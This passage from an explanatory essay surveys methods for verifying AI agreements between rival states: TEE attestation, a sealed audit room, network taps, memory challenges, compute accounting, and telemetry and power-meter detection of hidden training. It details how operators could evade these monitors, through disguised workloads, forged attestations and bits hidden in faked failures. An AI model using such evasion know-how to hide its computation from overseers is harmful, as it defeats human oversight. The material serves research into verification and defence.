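Cankaya assumes that proving time grows with the square root of a model's size, as it did in zkLLM's results, so a model 100 times as large would need 1,000 GPUs for the same guarantee, or 0.5% of the fleet. Nobody has shown that this trend continues beyond 13 billion weights. If proving time instead grew in proportion to size, the prover would need 10,000 GPUs, or 5% of the fleet. The calculation also uses requests of 2,048 tokens, while the average prompt on OpenRouter is more than twice as long.

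A more serious difficulty is that the table assumes honest records always pass. As long as the proof covers a fixed-point copy, many honest replies will differ somewhere from that copy's output, and the verifier has to allow for these differences. Sampling has reduced the computation needed for zero-knowledge proofs to a manageable level, at least for mid-sized models, but it doesn't prevent the mismatches caused by rounding.

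### Isolation, measurement and attestation

TEEs cost far less because the chip runs the model at close to its normal speed. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains how they work:

1. **Isolation.** The hardware keeps other software, including the operator's own, from reading the protected area. Many designs encrypt all data that leaves the processor for separate memory chips.
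2. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software and adds the hash to a record that later software cannot rewrite.
3. **Attestation.** The chip signs this record with a secret key that belongs to it alone. The signed report includes a fresh random number from the verifier, so the prover cannot reuse an old one. A certificate from the maker confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

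The verifier compares the signed hash with the hash of software it has examined. If they match, the verifier knows which software the chip loaded, without seeing any prompts or weights.

Early TEEs had room only for small programs. Newer processors from AMD and Intel can protect a whole virtual machine, which behaves like a complete computer, and Nvidia's H100 chip can also produce attestations. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have published designs that use TEEs to assure users that the companies cannot read their requests to an AI model. Gloria Z suggests that an auditor could use almost the same check as a user's app. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that lets a developer and an auditor who distrust each other test a model without exposing the model or the test questions.

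If the attested software in a TEE passes every request through a safety filter, the filter checks even the rare violations that random recomputation would miss because it only samples requests.

But an attestation covers only what was measured. Gloria Z notes that an audit of WhatsApp's design found that settings missing from the measurement were a source of vulnerabilities. The software can also contain mistakes, so someone has to review it, but companies may not want to publish their inference code. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, current TEEs are also typically impractical for large-scale inference with the biggest models, because the weights take up several terabytes.

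### Why a rival may not believe the signature

An attestation's reliability depends on the chip maker's keys. Anyone who can use or certify those keys could sign a report for software that never ran, without having the chip. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are American companies, so a Chinese verifier that received attestations from an American data centre would have to trust that the American government had not obtained the keys. If the data centre were in China and used the same chips, the Chinese government might worry that the chips leaked its secrets.

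The prover also has the chips in its own building. Chipmakers designed TEEs mainly to resist hostile software, and a company that rents out servers can add locks and cameras to guard against a dishonest employee. Under a treaty, the dishonest party might be the state that controls the building. Researchers have repeatedly broken commercial TEEs, sometimes through software and sometimes with physical access. Chipmakers can fix many of these weaknesses, but a state might not disclose the ones it finds.

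These risks may be tolerable for a customer or a domestic regulator. An operator that swaps in a cheaper model is unlikely to have the chip maker's help, and forging an attestation would probably cost more than the swap would save.

### One record in the audit room

Cankaya's preferred method needs at least three small clusters of computers in a sealed room in the prover's data centre. Each cluster has different hardware, software and suppliers. The prover trusts one cluster, the verifier another, and a third party the last, so the two sides don't have to trust the same chip.

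Suppose the online store's data centre falls under an agreement, and the verifier challenges the question about the parcel:

1. Network taps have already hashed the traffic that contained the question and reply.
2. The verifier sends the hash of the record it wants to check into the room over a one-way link.
3. The prover supplies the matching data, along with the weights, seed, batch size and other details of the run. Optical splitters give every cluster the same input.
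4. Each cluster hashes the data and confirms that it matches the commitment.
5. Each cluster recomputes the run and compares the result with the prover's claim.
6. Each cluster checks whether the model is on the approved list and whether the content breaks any rules.
7. The clusters compare verdicts. If they agree, the room releases one short message. For a record that passes, this could be just its hash.

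The verifier learns that the record was in order, but not that it was about a parcel.

The one-way link, or data diode, has only a laser at the verifier's end and only a detector in the room. The prover can tap the fibre and watch for light travelling the wrong way. Messages out of the room pass through a device belonging to the prover, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back and changes its timing. This removes anything the verifier's computer might have hidden in the wavelength or the delays. The verifier's computer receives a copy, so it can confirm that the prover didn't alter the message.

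These precautions matter because the verifier's computer handles the prover's weights. Nothing leaves the room until the prover's computer has reached the same verdict, so someone who tampered with only the verifier's computer could not use the verdicts to send out secrets. Without that rule, 3,200 pass-or-fail verdicts a day, at one bit each, could carry a dozen 256-bit encryption keys. The rule also requires the clusters to reproduce runs exactly, because rounding differences could otherwise lead to different verdicts even if neither computer had been tampered with.

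A computer simple enough to secure against all software attacks is too slow to run a large model. Cankaya therefore splits each cluster into a small trusted device and a powerful replay machine, which can contain ordinary, untrusted AI chips. The device gives the replay machine the inputs but not the result the prover claimed. A compromised replay machine therefore cannot copy the claimed result and can match it only by doing the computation correctly.

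### Untested parts and human guards

Nobody has built such a room for AI. Cankaya cites partial precedents in nuclear arms control, where researchers developed sealed systems that measure a warhead's radiation and show inspectors only whether it passes. Those systems did one fixed task on simple hardware, whereas an AI audit room would have to load new software, run models with hundreds of billions of weights and evaluate the meaning of texts.

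The scheme's complexity creates vulnerabilities that duplicating the clusters may not protect against. If the clusters share a design flaw, one attack could defeat them all. The working paper also leaves open who would supply the power, how to install each party's equipment safely, and which device would produce the input before the splitters copy it. Baker and colleagues also say that small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure still have to be built.

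The design also depends on people and cameras watching the hardware. Cankaya doesn't expect anyone to make hardware fully tamper-proof against a highly capable state in the near future. Leaks to the verifier are an especially difficult problem because even a few bits could matter. Three racks are much easier to guard than a whole data centre, but an agreement might cover many sites. Putting a room at each site would create more places where secrets could leak, while sharing a few rooms would require the prover to send its most sensitive data off-site.

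Zero-knowledge proofs would remove this risk, because the verifier's computers would never handle the data. Cankaya treats them as a "tentative plan B" until they mature.

### Should states seek a chip that both sides trust?

Cankaya advises researchers to give much lower priority to developing processors that two rival states could both trust. A complex chip can contain hidden changes that are almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. After three decades of work on trusted electronics for nuclear inspections, researchers have succeeded only with extremely simple chips, and a review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics. In Cankaya's design, both sides would have to inspect only parts such as optical splitters, which are essentially fused strands of glass.

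Gloria Z argues that governments would not have to persuade companies to build a separate system for hardware attestation, because companies already pay to develop TEEs for customers who want privacy. Some security chips now have open designs that anyone can examine, and a few of these chips are in commercial products. Baker and colleagues add that security features inside AI chips could eventually have the smallest margins of error of any technical method. But Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem, since an open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it.

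Cankaya's advice seems right for an agreement between rival states in the next few years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that specialised verification chips would take six to ten years to develop and deploy, while Cankaya wants a system that states can install within months. Even with the audit room, each state still needs at least one small device that it trusts, which is harder to obtain for countries without their own chip industry.

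The advice is less convincing as a reason to ignore the TEEs that already exist. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestations from hardware in an adversary's data centre are probably insufficient on their own, and recommends combining methods that fail in different ways. A covert adversary that forged attestations would still have to produce records that passed a random challenge in the audit room. If a record failed, the forged signature would make it much harder for the adversary to blame a technical fault.

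## Showing that no other computation was run

A log can pass every recomputation and still leave out another model that ran on the same chips. The verifier therefore has to rule out everything else the chips might have done, which it cannot do by repeating the reported work.

The verifier can instead limit unreported work by accounting for resources. Any computation takes chip time, memory and electricity, and most results are useful only once they leave the building. If the verifier knows how much of each resource was available and how much the reported work needed, the difference is the most that unreported work could have used. These limits are usually much rougher than those from sampling, and repeated measurement may not tighten them. For example, reading the electricity meter more often won't help if the verifier doesn't know how much electricity an honest computation should use.

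### Network taps around a data centre

The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose are part of a "Secure Gateway Device", which sits at the point where traffic entering the data centre has been decrypted but has not yet reached the servers. The chips may have no other connection to the outside. Outgoing replies travel in packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and the device handles them in four steps:

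1. It overwrites the parts of each packet that a sender can normally fill in freely, such as port numbers. The prover and the verifier each contribute random numbers for this, committing to them before revealing them, so neither side controls the result.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
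4. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of the hashes, so that it can confirm that the verifier receives nothing else.

The record of hashes covers all data sent over the network, whether or not the prover reported it in the log. When the verifier challenges a hash, the prover has to show which declared computation the underlying data came from. An undeclared reply would also have left a hash, but that hash would not correspond to any entry in the log.

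The prover has to store all this traffic. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each token of a streamed reply comes with about 200 bytes of packaging. A cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second would then send out almost 7 million gigabytes a day. They still expect storage to be a negligible fraction of the data centre's cost.

Nobody has built the device yet. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, because other researchers have built hardware that rewrites packets at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They also want security specialists to try to break the design.

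Some information could still get past the taps. By far the largest channel is information hidden in the model's replies, which exact recomputation would largely close. A prover could also send much smaller amounts by faking hardware failures, because the point at which a reply breaks off can carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 genuine failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips. If each faked failure carried up to 13 bits, a prover that kept to this rate could send little more than 1,000 bits a day, and the verifier could investigate an unusual number of failures. The design does not limit hidden messages sent into the data centre.

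The taps also do not prevent undeclared computation inside the building. A state could secretly train a model there and keep it on the servers until the agreement collapsed. Taps on the links between chips might reveal the heavy exchange of gradients involved in such training. Cankaya and colleagues leave these internal taps to later work and say the verifier also needs evidence of how the chips spent their time.

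### Leaving no room in memory

A chip can run a model efficiently only if the weights are in its memory. A memory challenge tests whether the memory holds the declared data and has no room for anything else. The prover first fills the spare memory with incompressible random data. At unpredictable times, the verifier sends a new random number and asks for a hash of that number and the entire contents of the memory. The prover cannot compute the hash in advance and must reply within a time limit.

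For example, suppose a chip has 100 gigabytes of memory and can read 2,000 gigabytes per second. The declared model takes up 70 gigabytes and random data fills the other 30. Reading everything takes 0.05 seconds. If an undeclared model has displaced 20 gigabytes of the random data, the chip has to fetch them from elsewhere, which takes 0.4 seconds over a link that carries 50 gigabytes per second. The chip would then miss a 0.1-second deadline. One challenge a minute would use less than 0.1% of the chip's time.

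Real servers are harder to check because part of their memory holds intermediate results that change with every token. The verifier would need to know what that memory should contain at the time of the challenge. If the weights are secret, a machine in the audit room would have to calculate the expected answer. A correct answer also verifies the memory's contents only at that moment. A prover that uses the declared model for undeclared requests needs little extra memory, so memory challenges are better at ruling out undeclared models than undeclared use of the declared one.

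Little published evidence exists on how well this would work on AI servers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes related tests for cases where the verifier trusts neither the chip nor the computer that controls it. The tests measure how long a chip takes to complete certain tasks and access data in its memory. These times changed when other work was competing for the chip, so they can indicate that the chip is busy, but they do not show that its memory contains only declared data.

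### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting compares the chip time a data centre had with the time its reported work should have taken. For example, a hypothetical site with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. The verifier estimates the time for each type of work by re-running a sample of it.

| Use | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' requests | 180,000 | 75% |
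| Declared training and testing | 24,000 | 10% |
| Switched off or under repair, as inspectors confirmed | 16,800 | 7% |
| Unexplained | 19,200 | 8% |

The unexplained 8% is equivalent to 800 chips working all day. There may be an innocent explanation, as chips lose time waiting for requests, waiting for each other and restarting after faults. But the verifier cannot exclude that they did something else. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, the unexplained time is enough for

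19,200 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.8 × 10²² operations

a day, or about 10²⁵ a year. For comparison, an American executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. This site could not secretly complete a run of that size within a year, but a site with 100,000 chips and the same 8% gap could.

The gap looks much worse if the agreement restricts which models may answer requests. At 2,000 tokens per second each, 800 chips could generate about 276 million undeclared 500-token replies a day.

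The true gap may also be larger than 8% if the prover has faster software than the verifier knows about. Saving 10% of the time spent on customers' requests would free another 18,000 chip-hours and raise the gap to 15.5%. If the verifier assumes the fastest known software as a precaution, an honest prover with slower software will appear to have spare chip-hours.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses compute accounting as a way to show that certain operations did not take place. It notes that the monitoring hardware proposed to support this accounting is still at an early stage of design.

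### Company logs under pressure

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, apply a similar method to AI companies. They want to slow AI development by moving computing power from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers. In their example, limits reduce the share of a company's computing power used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%. To confirm such a change, outsiders have to know how the company uses all its chips.

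Each company would log the chip-hours of every workload, along with details such as the user, chip type, model and data. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, separate capabilities research from everything else, and estimate how much computing capacity was idle. It might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

The company would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects it had not counted as capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to the computing they used. The sample would include a mislabelled project about 96% of the time if 10% of that computing were mislabelled, and about 45% of the time if 2% were. The auditor would still have to recognise the mislabelled project, and Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely.

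Dean and Larsen judge the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to get around it. Executives might lie, or employees might conspire without their knowledge. A company could also miscategorize capabilities research or use computing that its logs don't cover, and Dean and Larsen warn that both can happen without outright deception. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under this pressure.

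That figure is an estimate, not a trial result. If it refers to a share of all the company's computing, an auditor could still easily detect a fall from 66% to 20%. But in a company with a million chips, 6% would be 60,000 chips, more than enough for a secret project.

Idle chips are especially hard to verify from any log, because they have no workload to recompute. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company without limits, they make up 7% of the total and include spares, out-of-service chips and new racks not yet in use. An auditor needs separate evidence that these chips were idle, such as readings of their power use.

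### Telling training from inference by telemetry

AI chips continuously measure their own power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether these readings, known as telemetry, reveal that a chip is training a model. They took nine readings once a second, which did not noticeably slow the chips or reveal any weights or data. In training, each forward pass is followed by a backward pass, which calculates corrections to the weights and takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. Training on a text therefore takes roughly three times as much computing as running the model over it.

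Rahman and Tajdari used 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip to build a classifier that distinguished training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy. It performed just as well on most types of chip that were not in its training data.

They then spent five rounds disguising training workloads and improving the classifier in response. The table shows how often three versions of the classifier detected each group of disguises: the version from before the round, one retrained on every disguise except the one being tested, and one retrained on all of them.

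| Type of disguise | Earlier classifier | Retrained without this disguise | Retrained with this disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing how heavily the chip is used | 6–96% | 59–100% | 100% |
| Using less memory or imitating other software | 20–95% | 80–100% | 100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% | 100% |
| Combining several disguises on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
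| Spreading training over several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% | 100% |

The perfect scores in the last column are a poor guide to how the classifier would perform against a determined adversary, which would not give the verifier examples of its disguise. An adversary with a copy of the current classifier could test its disguise in private. The 6–100% in the bottom row most closely matches that case, and the verifier might achieve 43–87% after learning from similar attacks.

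The prospects are better for detecting large training runs. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised multi-chip training, even when its own training data left out the disguise being tested, partly because chips that train together exchange data in recognisable patterns. But they tested only four disguises for multi-chip training, on servers with up to eight chips, and none was designed to exploit knowledge of the classifier.

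False alarms would also be a problem at scale. The classifier misclassified about 3% of other work as training. In a data centre with 10,000 chips doing honest inference, the classifier would flag about 300 at any given time. The verifier could set a stricter threshold, but would then miss more training.

All these results assume that the readings are genuine, but the operator controls the chips that produce them. Rahman and Tajdari say that a real system would need readings that nobody can alter, a signed channel to the verifier and protected monitoring software. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) say that the necessary protections do not exist yet.

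The classifier also cannot reveal an undeclared model used only for inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that training and inference may become harder to distinguish as they become more technically similar.

### Power meters outside the operator's control

A verifier can put a sensor on a chip's power cable instead of trusting the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with a single chip, assuming that the operator fully controlled its software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that their classifier was 97% accurate on model families it was not trained on. It detected only 48–88% of workloads disguised in one particular way, but an additional test raised this to at least 98%.

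Kimpson's own method does not need examples of forbidden work. The verifier records the chip's electric current during declared work and later raises an alarm if the current looks different. This is closer to a test of completeness because it checks whether the work was declared, rather than whether it was training. On one chip with a small model, the method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

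The method depends on clean reference recordings, which the verifier has to make on the operator's chip. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so a verifier would have noticed the mistake. Contamination can be harder to notice. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss the best-hidden training entirely, without causing more false alarms. Kimpson therefore advises verifiers to witness the recordings and to test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work. A data centre that serves many models would need many more recordings, and nobody has tested the method at that scale.

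One meter on the supply of a whole data centre would be easier to guard than a sensor on every chip. During training, power use rises and falls about once a second as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated data. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but at least 87% of the disguised runs were still detectable over a full day. In small training experiments, this disguise also required 93–267% more computing to train an equally good model. The detection rates still need confirming at a real data centre, where other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

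A meter is less useful for measuring how much computing took place. The energy an operation needs depends on the number format, the values and the chip's voltage, all of which the prover controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much work this uncertainty could hide. Suppose that declared work uses a share *h* of a machine's capacity, that each declared operation costs between r₁ and r₂ units of energy, and that each hidden operation costs *c*. If the hidden work fits into the remaining machine time, and leaving aside cooling and other overheads, the meter cannot exclude hidden work of up to

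h · (r₂ − r₁) / c

as a share of the machine's capacity. If *h* is one half, declared operations cost 0.8 to 1.2 units and hidden ones cost 0.5, the result is 40%. If the verifier recomputes the declared work and finds that it costs between 1.00 and 1.05 units, the result falls to 5%.

The limit on hidden work, calculated from measurements of Nvidia A100 chips, was 116% in the worst case. It can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The limit rests on several pessimistic assumptions at once, but Kimpson and colleagues also found a way to schedule work that would hide at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions, which included recomputing the declared work.

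Recomputation therefore also helps to show completeness, because the verifier learns from it how much energy and time the reported work should have needed. But even the 5.9% limit is loose compared with the 0.1% limit that a few thousand random checks can place on the share of false records.

### Data centres that nobody declared

Taps, memory challenges, accounts and meters require a known site, so they provide no evidence about chips elsewhere. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared sites from their design's scope. Two rival states cannot solve the problem alone. The essay in War on the Rocks points out that an agreement between China and the United States would depend on other countries that host chips and cloud services.

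One proposed remedy is to track the chips. In a newsletter, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises a paper by MIRI researchers on how to stop or slow AI progress. The paper lists tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors as one of the necessary capabilities. If factories had made five million chips and inspectors could find 4.85 million, 150,000 would be missing. Some of those might be broken or wrongly recorded, but 150,000 chips could fill 15 data centres as large as the one in the accounting example. The count would be least reliable for chips sold before tracking began. In a country with its own chip industry, inspectors would also have to monitor the factories.

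Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared sites without the other side's consent. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that they develop ways to monitor AI computing in this way, and that the US government close gaps in its controls on AI chips. Large sites are hard to hide. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, and satellites may be able to detect the power lines and the heat. A site with 1,000 chips would need only 1.5 megawatts, about as much as a large office building. Agencies are therefore much better at ruling out a hidden site for large training runs than a small one for inference, though a whistleblower might reveal either.

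A developer could also divide a large project among several sites or cloud companies to stay below a reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring and outline a possible detection method based on what cloud providers could realistically observe. Rahman and Tajdari note that detection depends on each provider correctly classifying the work on its own chips. The method would not help if the provider were an accomplice or nobody knew the site existed.

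How precise the checks at declared sites need to be also depends on how large an undeclared site could stay hidden. An 8% gap at a 100,000-chip site is equivalent to 8,000 chips. If intelligence agencies would probably find an undeclared site of that size, cheating within the gap is safer, and the verifier should try to narrow it. But if an undeclared site of that size could stay hidden, narrowing the gap would achieve little, because a state could cheat there instead.
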